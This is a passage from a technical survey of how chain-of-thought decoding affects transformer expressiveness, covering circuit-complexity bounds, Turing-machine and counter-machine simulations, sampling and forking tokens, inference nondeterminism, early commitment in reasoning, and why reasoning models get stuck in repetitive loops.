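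A logarithmic number of steps adds almost nothing because a Boolean circuit can try every chain of thought at once. If each token is a 0 or a 1, ten steps allow only 1,024 chains. For each chain, the circuit checks in parallel whether every token is the one the transformer would produce from the preceding text, then uses the answer from the only chain that passes. Li and colleagues note that with about $\log n$ steps the number of chains is a power of $n$, so the circuit remains small enough for $\mathrm{TC}^0$. Merrill and Sabharwal had proved only a weaker bound, that such transformers stay within the problems a Turing machine can solve with logarithmic memory. The method fails at 1,000 steps because the circuit would have to check $2^{1000}$ chains.

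With a linear number of steps, a transformer can run a finite automaton by writing down its state after each input symbol. In the cups example, each written token names one of the 120 arrangements. Each pass only has to apply one shuffle. It reads the newest token, uses attention to fetch the next shuffle from the input, and writes the resulting arrangement.

Li and colleagues tested this prediction on small transformers. Some models learned to produce only the answer. A control group was trained to output the intermediate arrangements but could not use them as input, and a third group generated the arrangements as a chain of thought. The models with a chain of thought solved the cups task, while accuracy without one was usually about 20%, the rate for guessing one number out of five. The control models did worse despite training on the same intermediate results, so the benefit came at least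 partly from feeding those results back as input.

### One token for each gate

Li and colleagues also proved that a constant-depth transformer that writes about $T(n)$ tokens can solve any problem that Boolean circuits with $T(n)$ gates can solve. Constant precision is enough if the length of the transformer's vectors grows in proportion to $\log n$, so that every position can have its own encoding.

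In the proof, the model writes the value of one gate per token. Take a circuit in which input 1 is 0, input 2 is 1, gate 3 negates input 1, and gate 4 is the AND of input 2 and gate 3. The position encoding at token 2 specifies that the next gate is the NOT of input 1. Attention fetches the value of input 1, the feed-forward layer negates it, and the model writes a 1. The encoding at token 3 specifies the AND of values 2 and 3, and the model again writes a 1. Each pass computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is, because every value returns to the first layer as a token.

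This theorem helps the transformer considerably by storing the circuit's wiring in the position encodings and using a different transformer for each input length. A non-uniform family of circuits can have answers built in that no procedure could compute, so the class for polynomially many steps, P/poly, includes some problems that no Turing machine can solve. Merrill and Sabharwal's result is closer to a real model in this respect because one set of weights works for every length, although the precision has to grow with the length.

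### A Turing machine in a text that only grows

The decoding loop cannot overwrite a tape, so Merrill and Sabharwal have each token record the Turing machine's new control state, the symbol it just wrote and the direction its head moved. The chain of thought does not contain the tape itself, so each forward pass reconstructs the one cell it needs from these records.

For example, a machine can add one to 1011, the binary form of eleven. The digits are in cells 1 to 4, and the head starts on cell 4. In the control state "carry", the machine turns a 1 into a 0 and moves left. When it meets a 0, it writes a 1, changes to the control state "return" and moves right. In "return", it moves right without changing the digits and halts at the first blank cell.

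| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where the symbol comes from | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | input | carry, 0, left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | input | carry, 0, left |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | input | return, 1, right |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | token from step 2 | return, 0, right |
| 5 | 4 | 0 | token from step 1 | return, 0, right |
| 6 | 5 | blank | no input or token | halt, blank, stay |

The tape now holds 1100, which is twelve. Step 4 is the first at which the machine returns to a cell it has changed, and the input still has a 1 there. To read the right symbol, the pass at step 4 works as follows:

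1. The newest token gives the control state, "return".
2. An attention head adds up the moves so far. Two moves to the left and one to the right make −1, so the head of the machine is on cell 4 − 1 = 3.
3. Another attention head finds the latest token that wrote to cell 3, which is the one from step 2, and copies its symbol, 0. If there were no such token, the pass would use the input symbol at cell 3.
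4. A feed-forward layer looks up the rule for "return" and 0 and produces the next token.

The search in the third operation relies on the cell number for step 2, which the tokens don't include. An earlier pass computed that number at the position of the token from step 2, and the later pass finds it through attention to the cached vectors.

Attention computes averages, not sums, which complicates the second operation. The moves before step 4 average −1/3 over three tokens, and the move before step 2 averages −1 over one token, although both sums are −1. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with a layer-norm hash. In simplified form, each position stores the average and 1 divided by the number of tokens, so one position stores (−1/3, 1/3) and the other stores (−1, 1). These pairs point in the same direction, so layer normalisation makes them identical by rescaling them to the same length, and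 comparing them gives a score of 1. For the cell that the machine changed in step 3, two places from the start, the score is about 0.95. If there are several matches, a small extra term makes the latest one score highest.

### Softmax and rounding

The difference between 1 and 0.95 is easy to detect, but it shrinks quickly on a longer tape. For cells 100 and 101 places from the start, the score of the wrong cell is about 0.999999995, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit floating point. Averaging hard attention would still pick the right cell in exact arithmetic, but a softmax head would need very large weights to do so, because it spreads its attention over nearly equal scores. Brösamle and Eckstein criticize the earlier constructions for this and show that rounding can break them on short texts, even at 32 bits.

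Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction keeps the scores well apart by storing only −1, 0 and 1 in the residual stream, with positions written as binary digits. Every so often, the model writes out the tape head's position in binary, and later layers add the moves made since then. The layers find the last visit to a cell by binary search. An extra feed-forward layer corrects rounding errors of up to 1/4. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a standard 16-bit format would be enough for texts of up to about $10^{38}$ tokens. They also wrote a program that turns a Turing machine into a working transformer, and checked the construction on random machines.

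However, the number of layers and the length of the vectors grow with the logarithm of the running time, so a transformer built for a million steps is too small for some longer computations. The result therefore suits real models, which have a fixed size and a maximum length, but it doesn't prove that one softmax transformer can run a given Turing machine for any length of time.

*Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves the claim in its title by simulating a counter machine, which has a few counters in place of a tape. The machine can add fixed amounts to its counters and test whether they are zero, and this is enough to compute everything that a Turing machine can. The simulation doesn't have to search for a tape cell, because a counter's value depends only on how many tokens of each kind the model has written, not on where they are. Softmax attention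 can count these tokens easily.

They are very slow, however. A tape of 40 binary cells becomes a number of up to about a trillion, and a counter machine changes such a number only by fixed amounts. According to Brösamle and Eckstein, the length of the chain of thought in this construction is exponential in the running time of the Turing machine, while their own construction uses about one token per step. Jiang and colleagues also multiply the attention scores by $\log n$ and allow feed-forward neurons that switch abruptly from 0 to 1. Without position encodings, their counting programs can handle inputs made of one repeated letter, or of blocks of letters in a fixed order, but cannot recognise palindromes. Adding relative position encodings, which give a head information about how two positions relate, extends the result to all inputs.

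Turing completeness depends heavily on position encodings and growing precision. Ahvonen and colleagues studied transformers with softmax attention, fixed precision and no position encodings. They used the older encoder–decoder design, which reads the input with a separate network. The decoding loop gives such a model almost no extra power. The model either stops or falls into a cycle in which no token occurs twice, and it can recognise only properties that depend on how often each input token occurs, counted up to some maximum.

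### How short a chain of thought can be

None of these constructions shows that a long chain is necessary. For example, a Turing machine must in the worst case read every bit of a string to find out whether it contains a 0, but a transformer can do it in one pass with one attention head. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such shortcut exists for several problems. The proofs assume unique hard attention, in which each head reads exactly one position.

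For parity, they proved that the chain must grow at least in proportion to the number of input bits, $n$. Their proof first fixes some input bits so that the attention heads focus on them. Every vector in the network then depends on at most $c$ of the remaining free bits, where $c$ doesn't grow with $n$. If the model has $L$ layers with $H$ heads each and writes $k$ tokens, fixing at most $c \cdot H \cdot L \cdot k$ more bits determines every token in the chain, including the answer. If $k$ grew more slowly than $n$, a long enough input would still have free bits, and changing one of them could not change the answer. This is a contradiction, because changing any bit changes the parity.

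The same method shows that a transformer needs no chain of thought to recognize regular languages in $\mathrm{AC}^0$, but for every other regular language the chain must grow at least linearly with input length. Multiplication, finding a median and graph reachability also require at least linear chains.

These bounds do not automatically apply to real models, because softmax attention can read many positions at once. Parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, and other researchers have constructed transformers that compute it in one pass. Amiri and colleagues nevertheless found experimental results that fit the bounds. They trained softmax transformers on parity for up to 500 bits, with a chain of thought that gave the parity of the first bit, the first two bits and so on. The models still succeeded when the chain kept only every second or third of these values, but failed when it kept fewer. A chain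 of dots helped much less, even when it was longer than the input. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini also wrote chains that grew at least linearly with the input length.

Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, asked whether more steps always help. For any reasonable $r(n) \ge n$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, they proved that

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r^{1+\varepsilon})$$

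so some problem is solvable with $n^{1.01}$ steps but not with $n$. Theorists have known a similar result for Turing machines since the 1960s. Combining it with Merrill and Sabharwal's bounds immediately gives a coarser version, because

$$\mathrm{CoT}(r) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(r^3) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(r^9) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(r^9)$$

To close the gap between $r$ and $r^9$, Le and colleagues pad the input with meaningless symbols. The number of steps allowed depends on the input's length, so padding makes a given number of steps smaller relative to that length. This lets them show that if $r^{1+\varepsilon}$ steps were no better than $r$, then $r^{1+2\varepsilon}$ steps would be no better than $r^{1+\varepsilon}$. Repeating the argument would make $r^9$ steps no better than $r$, which the coarse version rules out. The hard part of the proof is making a transformer ignore the padding.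 Their theorem doesn't identify a specific natural problem that needs the extra steps, and it requires logarithmic precision and idealised attention.

### Weights that exist and weights that training finds

The positive theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training has to find them by small adjustments from a random start. Merrill and Sabharwal note that only the upper bounds carry over directly to trained models, since no training method can find weights that do not exist. For example, transformers can express parity in one pass, but researchers have repeatedly failed to train them to compute it on long inputs without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues, following earlier work by Hahn and Rofin, attribute this to parity's sensitivity to every bit. Weights that compute such a function in one pass lie in a very narrow minimum of the training objective, where a slight change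 ruins the result. A chain of thought widens this minimum by making each step depend on only a few tokens.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem about learning. It concerns an idealised procedure that finds a transformer that produces the right chains on all inputs up to some length, favouring simpler transformers over complicated ones. For every problem that their counting programs can solve, once that length is large enough, the procedure always finds a transformer that is correct on inputs of any length. This is stronger than a proof that such a transformer exists, because it explains how a model could generalise from short examples to long ones. But developers use gradient descent instead of this procedure, and the theorem does not give the length of training inputs required.

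Brösamle and Eckstein tested how well theory predicts what models learn. They trained small transformers to imitate a search algorithm on very hard Sudokus, with chains of up to 16,384 tokens. A model with 6 layers performed poorly long before reaching that length. Moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference, although the older theorems suggest that higher precision should help. Going from 6 layers to 8, as their own theorem suggests, solved the problem. The experiment covers one task and one algorithm, and the models learned from complete records of that algorithm's steps, which are much more regular than ordinary text.

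### Finite windows and accumulating errors

Real models are not literally Turing complete, because their context window limits the text they can process, to 256,000 tokens in Kolaitis and Sengupta's example. There are only finitely many texts of that length, so a greedy model that keeps only the latest tokens must eventually stop or repeat itself. The same is true of a laptop, because its memory is finite. Calling either one Turing complete describes its design and assumes that someone could always add more memory.

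The window doesn't have to limit the number of steps, though. In what Brösamle and Eckstein call summarized chain of thought, the model occasionally writes a summary of the tape, the control state and the position of the head. Unlike in the ordinary decoding loop, the software then deletes the rest of the text and continues from the summary alone. They proved that the window has to grow only with the number of cells the Turing machine uses, while the total number of tokens remains proportional to the machine's running time. A summary after every step would add too many tokens, so the model writes one only after a stretch of work about as long as the last summary.

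A long run also gives errors more chances to occur. If each step is correct with probability 0.999, and errors are independent and never corrected, the probability that 1,000 steps are all correct is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For 10,000 steps it is less than 0.005%. Choosing a token removes small errors inside the model, because a slightly inaccurate vector usually still leads to the same token. But a wrong token isn't corrected this way, and it becomes part of the input for every later pass.

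Neither assumption has to hold in practice. Errors may cluster in a few difficult places, and a model may correct its mistakes. Error rates can also be far lower than one in a thousand. Brösamle and Eckstein trained a larger model with summaries on Sudokus that needed at most 4,096 tokens. It then solved 92 of the 100 hardest puzzles in the test set, which needed between 1 and 9 million tokens each. If a single wrong token would have spoiled a solution, the model made fewer than one error in 12 million tokens. The model probably succeeded largely because the search needs no more memory for a hard Sudoku than for an easy one. A language model reasoning about an open question has no exact procedure like this search to follow.

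### Sampling instead of greedy choice

The theorems about decoding steps assume that the model always writes the token with the top score. Random sampling can cause errors even with perfect weights, but a construction can make them rare by giving the correct token a large lead. If the top score is higher than all the others by at least $g$, and the vocabulary has $V$ tokens, the probability of sampling a different token is at most $V e^{-g}$. With a vocabulary of 262,000 tokens, a lead of 24 keeps the total risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, and each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds only 2.3 to the required lead. A construction can produce this lead by multiplying its final matrix by a constant. Trained models often give several tokens similar scores, so this argument does not apply to them.

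A transformer could also use sampling to run randomised algorithms, by giving two tokens equal scores at certain steps so that the draw between them acts as a coin toss. The class BPP contains the problems that such algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Many theorists conjecture that BPP equals P, in which case sampling would not enlarge the set of problems that a transformer can solve with polynomially many steps.

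## Sampled tokens as branches, and how the loop ends

A coin toss between two tokens with equal scores is the simplest kind of sampling. When the scores differ, the software divides each score $z_i$ by a setting $T$, called the temperature, and then applies softmax:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Sampling draws the next token at random, using probabilities computed from the model's scores. Suppose a model has just written "That gives 12," and only two tokens have a realistic chance of following, "so" with a score of 2.0 and "but" with a score of 1.5. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 62% and 38%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap between the scores, and the probabilities become 73% and 27%. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of the top token approaches 100%, which is why greedy decoding (always picking the top token) is also called "temperature zero".

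To make the draw, the software can generate a random number between 0 and 1, then write "so" if the number is below 0.62 and "but" otherwise. The decoding loop therefore contains an `if`, in the code outside the network.

A second method gives the same probabilities but separates the random part from the rest. The software generates a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary, turns it into a noise term $g_i$, and picks the token with the highest sum:

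$$\text{token} = \arg\max_i \left(\frac{z_i}{T} + g_i\right), \qquad g_i = -\ln(-\ln u_i)$$

Noise of this form follows the Gumbel distribution. The token with the highest sum also has the smallest value of $(-\ln u_i)\,/\,e^{z_i/T}$, which behaves like the waiting time for a random event with rate $e^{z_i/T}$. The draw therefore picks the token whose event happens first. The chance that a given event happens first is its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the softmax formula.

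Suppose the random numbers are 0.3 for "so" and 0.6 for "but". The noise terms are then −0.19 and 0.67. At temperature 1, the sums are 1.81 and 2.17, so the software writes "but". At temperature 0.5, the same noise gives 3.81 and 3.67, and it writes "so". Once the noise is fixed, the choice is an ordinary branch on computed values. Software can fix the noise by starting its random number generator from a known seed. SGLang, a program for running language models, accepts a seed with each request so that users can get repeatable output at temperatures above zero, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

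### Branches in code and branches in data

In the five-line program, an even number sends control to block D and an odd number to block E, which contain different code. A sampled token, by contrast, changes only the input to the next forward pass, which runs the same layers with the same weights whether the token was "so" or "but".

An interpreter is a closer comparison. This is a program that runs other programs by reading their instructions one at a time:

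```
while True:
    instruction = program[position]
    position = position + 1
    if   instruction.kind == "ADD":  add(instruction)
    elif instruction.kind == "JUMP": position = instruction.target
    elif instruction.kind == "HALT": break
```

The interpreter's own control-flow graph is the same for every program it runs. When it runs the Collatz program, that program's loop and branch are in the interpreter's data. Similarly, a transformer's weights stay fixed while the text determines what the layers do with them. A run can therefore contain loops and branches that appear nowhere in the network's architecture, and the weights alone aren't enough to predict them.

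Generating tokens differs from running a program in an interpreter in several ways. An interpreter looks up each instruction in a table, so "ADD" always means the same thing, while the effect of "but" depends on all the text before it. There is also no separate piece of code for "but", since the layers select by weighting. A programmer writes the whole program before the interpreter starts, including the branches that a given run won't take, whereas a language model writes its instructions as it goes, so the branches it doesn't take are never written. "JUMP" can send the interpreter back to an earlier instruction, but the decoding loop always continues at the end of the text.

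Branches in a program usually merge again, as D and E do at block F. The decoding loop only appends, so two texts that differ in one token never become identical again, and in this strict sense every sampled token is a branch. But a model may well reach the same answer whether it writes "so" or "thus", and finding the tokens that change the answer takes experiments.

### Which tokens change the outcome

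In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for forking tokens, where swapping in a probable alternative substantially changes the distribution of outcomes. They had GPT-3.5 write a base answer to a question. At every token of this answer, they substituted up to ten candidates with a probability of at least 5% and had the model finish the text 30 times for each. A second model extracted the final answer from each completion. These final answers, weighted by probability, gave an outcome distribution for every position in the base answer. Resampling one base answer took about a million tokens, so the study covered only 30 questions from each of seven tasks.

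Bigelow and colleagues then measured how far each outcome distribution was from the one at the first token, and used a statistical model to detect sudden changes in this distance. They also estimated a survival rate, the probability that no token sampled along the whole base answer causes a large shift in the outcome distribution. With two possible answers, a shift of about 42 percentage points would count as large.

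| Task | Base answers with a sudden change | Mean survival rate |
|---|---|---|
| Following coin flips | 0% | 0.20 |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% | 0.27 |
| Mathematical word problems, open answer | 27% | 0.18 |
| Mathematical word problems, multiple choice | 30% | 0.33 |
| Questions that combine several facts | 32% | 0.26 |
| Exam questions from many subjects | 43% | 0.13 |
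| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% | 0.30 |

The coin-flip task has no sudden changes but a low survival rate. This is possible because the measure of sudden changes follows the base answer, while the survival rate also counts alternatives that the model didn't write. A run can therefore have no sudden changes even if other tokens could have led to a different answer at many points.

Some forks were at words that obviously matter. One question required the model to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Robin Tunney, the correct answer, was the most likely outcome until the model wrote "Mia" as the 34th token. After that, nearly every rollout ended with Mia Sara. In a physics question, the model wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer. It then gave "9" a probability of 54% and "8" a probability of 29%, and wrote 9.8. Other forks were harder to anticipate.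 In one word problem, the likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis or wrote "by".

The exact rates are uncertain. Bigelow and colleagues weighted each rollout by its probability, although probable rollouts already appear more often in a sample. For long texts, a few of the 30 rollouts could dominate the result, which would add noise and could create false forks. The printed formula for the survival rate also subtracts a product of small numbers from 1, which would give values near 1, so the reported values presumably come from the standard formula. The individual examples are more convincing than the percentages, and they show that one token can redirect a run.

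### High-entropy tokens

Resampling at every token is far too expensive for use in training. Entropy is a cheaper measure, which the software can compute directly from the probabilities of the next token:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. The choice between "so" and "but" at 62% and 38% has an entropy of 0.66.

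Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, and computed the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that the model gave almost all the probability to one token, and only 20% were above 0.672. The tokens with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often begin a new step. Word endings and pieces of code or formulas had the lowest.

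They then set the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above and below 0.672. Lowering the temperature for the high-entropy tokens hurt the model's scores much more than lowering it for the others. Raising it for the high-entropy tokens gave much better results than raising it for the others, which could turn the text into nonsense.

The main experiment used a kind of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several solutions, a program checks the final answers, and training raises the probability of the tokens in correct solutions. Wang and colleagues updated three models only at the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. The smallest model did about as well as it did with updates at every token. The 14-billion-parameter model scored about 5 points higher than with updates at every token on both the 2024 and 2025 contests, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 7.7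 and 11.0 points higher. Training only on the other 80% of tokens made the results much worse.

Part of this follows from the training rule. If a token already has a probability of 0.999, the update at that token is close to zero because the probability can barely rise. That explains why half the tokens contribute little, but not why leaving out the tokens of middling entropy improved the larger models.

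Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forking tokens", but entropy measures uncertainty about the next token. Bigelow and colleagues use "fork" to mean a change in the final outcome. If "so" and "thus" are equally likely and lead to the same answers, the entropy is high but there is no fork. A token with a 5% probability can also be a fork at a low-entropy position, if choosing it changes the outcome. The temperature and training experiments support the claim that many important choices are among the uncertain tokens, although they do not test individual tokens.

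### A different branch at temperature zero

The same prompt can produce different texts even under greedy decoding, which should always give the same one. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

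He attributes the variation to how servers group requests. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums, which changes the rounding. A user's text can therefore depend on how busy the server is. A more common explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of additions. He rejects this for the forward pass, because the usual software repeats its additions in the same order when it receives the same set of requests. With routines that add numbers in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

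The Feynman test doesn't show whether the differences mattered, because the texts were all short biographies and nobody compared their content. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, small rounding differences in early tokens can lead to different chains of thought and affect accuracy, even under greedy decoding.

### Whether the choice comes before the token

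Bigelow and colleagues suggest that language models decide what to say as they go. They argue that a person who mistakenly says "hole" instead of "hotel" would correct the word, while a language model might change the story to fit the hole. One objection is that the network's internal vectors may already determine the outcome before any token expresses it, in which case the token that looks like a branch only reflects an earlier choice.

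Rhymed verse gives a simple example of such planning, since the words in a line have to lead up to its rhyme. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, who found that Anthropic's model Claude plans the rhyme word before it completes the line. The planned word then partly determines the words that come before it.

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer. Esakkiraja and colleagues looked for signs that two such models choose early whether to call a tool, such as a search function. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal vectors, to predict this choice just before the first token of the chain of thought. Given one case with a tool call and one without, the probe scored the tool-call case higher more than 90% of the time, for both models and on both sets of test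 questions. Its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the chain of thought in more than 80% of cases.

A probe may only detect features of the prompt that go with tool calls, such as a tool that suits the request. To test whether the signal had any influence, the team took the vector from the average "no tool" case to the average "tool" case and added it to the residual stream or subtracted it. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, the test set and the direction. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model explained that it couldn't play music, while the altered model reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100.

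These results show that the direction influences the choice and that the chain of thought can rationalise a change caused by adding the vector. The team kept adding the vector while the model was writing, so the results do not show that the choice was final before the chain of thought began.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tracked how a model's answer changes over its chain of thought. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn, inserted the marker that ends the thinking phase, prompted the model for its answer, and recorded that answer and its probability. In more than 3,000 chains by gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump in probability was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so one sentence usually took the model from no clear answer to its final one. They call this sentence the commitment boundary. On average, it came after 13–23% of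 the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test set. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) studies the same pattern by counting how often the predicted answer switches and how many tokens follow the last switch.

The sentences before the boundary did affect the answer. In many chains, the model first gave a different answer an average probability of 0.69 and later dropped it. These chains averaged 688 tokens, compared with 306 for the others. Scalena and colleagues also changed 20% of the numbers in parts of chains by gpt-oss-20b. When they changed numbers before the boundary and cut off the rest of the chain, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs. When they changed numbers after the boundary and kept the whole chain, it stayed the same in 95%.

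Their conclusion that the later sentences have little or no influence is somewhat too strong. When half the later numbers were changed, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, even though the correct working was still in the text. They also studied only chains that made the model much more confident in its answer to a question it could not answer directly. This excluded easy questions, where the answer may be available before the first token.

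Cutting a chain short shows what the model would answer now, while resampling shows what it would answer if it continued. In a long multiplication, almost every rollout may end in the same product, so the outcome is nearly certain from the start, even though a forced answer would be wrong until the model had written most of the digits. Resampling is the better test of whether a token is a branch, because an internal commitment that later tokens cannot undo would make every rollout end the same way. For the actress question, the most likely answer had a probability of only about 40% at the first token, so any plans in the model's vectors at that point did not determine the answer.

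### Three ways out of the loop

The decoding loop checks for a stop token with ordinary code, but the forward pass computes that token's score, so the real exit condition is in the weights. Above temperature zero, whether the loop exits at a given step is also random. As with the five-line program, which nobody has proved stops for every starting number, there is no guarantee that the model will ever produce a stop token. Only the length limit ensures that the loop ends.

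Reasoning models also write an end-of-thinking marker, which ends the chain of thought while the decoding loop continues with the answer. Because the marker is an ordinary token, software can insert it before the model would have written it. Scalena and colleagues did this with a probe that read the model's vectors after each sentence and signalled when the answer seemed settled. They trained the probe on solutions to a set of mathematics problems. On problems of the same kind, it cut a median of 35% of the chain of thought for gpt-oss-20b, 48% for Qwen3-14B and 55% for the Gemma model, and they report almost no loss of accuracy. The probe was less reliable on Gemma, where it signalled too early in 16% of chains and missed the point where the answer settled in 25%.

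Software can also delay the exit. It can set the marker's score so low that the model never picks it, or replace the marker with a word such as "Wait" and let generation continue. The extra tokens give the model a chance to find a mistake. These tokens are more likely to be wasted if the answer has already stopped changing, as it had in most of the second half of Scalena and colleagues' chains.

### Turning back

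A search program that reaches a dead end restores an earlier state and tries the next option. The decoding loop can't restore an earlier state, so a model backtracks by writing more text. After "Wait" or "But", it may restart the problem from an earlier point, with the failed attempt still in the text.

The word "wait" alone doesn't show whether the model is reconsidering. It had one of the highest average entropies in Wang and colleagues' data, as expected at a real decision point, and models do drop early answers for better ones. But Scalena and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b also often began sentences with hedging words after the commitment boundary, when rechecking rarely changed anything.

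A model can also backtrack and then repeat the same mistake. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes a small model that had to count the eight-digit numbers divisible by 22 that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once. The model correctly split the condition into divisibility by 2 and by 11, but made a mistake with divisibility by 11 and reached a contradiction. It then restarted the analysis several times, making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction each time.

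### Caught in repetition

Pipis and colleagues measured how often reasoning models get stuck like this. They ran open models on AIME problems and counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. Under greedy decoding, 76% of responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped, compared with 37% for a 32-billion-parameter version. OpenThinker3-1.5B, which was trained on solutions from the larger QwQ-32B, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of its responses to the hardest problems and 13% of its responses to the easiest.

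*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoopBench, a test of 700 problems that tend to cause repetition, including long division, square roots, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and logical paradoxes. The paper distinguishes loops of repeated digits from loops of repeated statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
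| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

Digit loops affected every kind of model, while statement loops were mostly a problem of reasoning models. Duan and colleagues found no clear relation between looping and model size. This seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues, but they compared sizes within a family of models, and in Duan and colleagues' figures the pattern depends on the family. In the DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen series, the looping rate falls from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but it stays at about 30% for Qwen3 models from 8 to 32 billion. Across families, size does not reliably predict looping. Two other models distilled from DeepSeek-R1,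 each with 8 billion parameters, looped less than any model in the Distill-Qwen series. The problems in LoopBench are also an extreme case. On AIME, none of the six closed models in the study looped with thinking turned off, and only one did with thinking turned on.

The gap between student and teacher suggests to Pipis and colleagues that loops come from imperfect learning, since a perfect copy of the teacher would loop no more than the teacher does. They propose two ways in which this could happen. The first starts at a step where the teacher makes progress with probability $1-p$ and goes back with probability $p$. If the student cannot tell which of $n$ possible steps is the right one, the best it can do in training is to divide the probability of progress equally:

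$$P(\text{each possible step}) = \frac{1-p}{n}, \qquad P(\text{going back}) = p$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student assigns 14% to each forward step and 30% to going back. Greedy decoding from the student therefore goes back every time, even though the teacher's most likely action is to go forward.

They tested this by training a small transformer to find a path through a graph with five branches, using examples that sometimes returned to the start. The model went back and forth between the start and the junction, and under greedy decoding it reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing a branch. In another version, where the training examples also included wrong branches, the model did much better at higher temperatures. At temperature 1 it still took 67 steps on average, compared with about 25 for a perfect learner, so a higher temperature gets the model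 out of the loop but doesn't help it choose the right branch.

The second mechanism needs only small errors. The training examples chose among the five branches at random, so the correct probability for each was 20%. The trained model gave some branches slightly higher probabilities, and these tended to be the same branches each time it returned to the junction. Under greedy decoding it kept retrying them and reached the goal in 44% of cases, compared with about 99% at the positive temperatures tested. The second-ranked branch also tended to stay the same, although greedy decoding never picked it, so the model was not merely copying its last choice. Training on examples that chose unvisited branches slightly more often removed these loops completely.

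Repetition also strengthens itself, because a model that repeats a text assigns a higher probability to repeating it again. If the chance of leaving a loop is 10% in every round, only 12% of runs are still in it after 20 rounds. If the chance starts at 10% but halves with each round, about 81% of runs never leave. Pipis and colleagues produced this effect in the graph task by making just one training example in a thousand an endless loop.

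Duan and colleagues examined the internal states of two models at this point. When a loop began, the entropy of the next token fell almost to zero. After several repeats, the vectors at the same word in successive rounds pointed in almost exactly the same direction. The text kept growing, so the full state never repeated, but the new tokens barely changed what the layers computed. Duan and colleagues attribute this to attention that concentrates on the beginning of the text and on the most recent tokens. Once the recent tokens are all repeats, little else influences the next one.

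Before a statement loop, the model's sentences kept returning to the same few ideas without yet repeating any wording, and words like "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent and received more attention. Duan and colleagues argue that this concentration of attention drives the loop. Their comparison of 50 looping and 50 normal texts does not establish that, since being stuck on a problem might cause both the words and the loop. The pattern is still useful as a warning, and they used the accompanying shift in the model's vectors to predict statement loops before the repetition began.

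## How one iteration reads and updates the state

A model that runs a loop through its chain of thought has to do one round of work at each repetition. If a round takes a single decoding step, one forward pass has to do all of the following:

```
s = the current state
x = the next input
s = F(s, x)
write s
```

The Collatz program doesn't need the second line, because each value of `n` depends only on the previous one. A program that adds up a list needs that line and also has to keep its place in the list. Researchers have found components that do each of these jobs. The most complete accounts come from small transformers trained on artificial tasks, and researchers know much less about large language models.

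### Finding the next input

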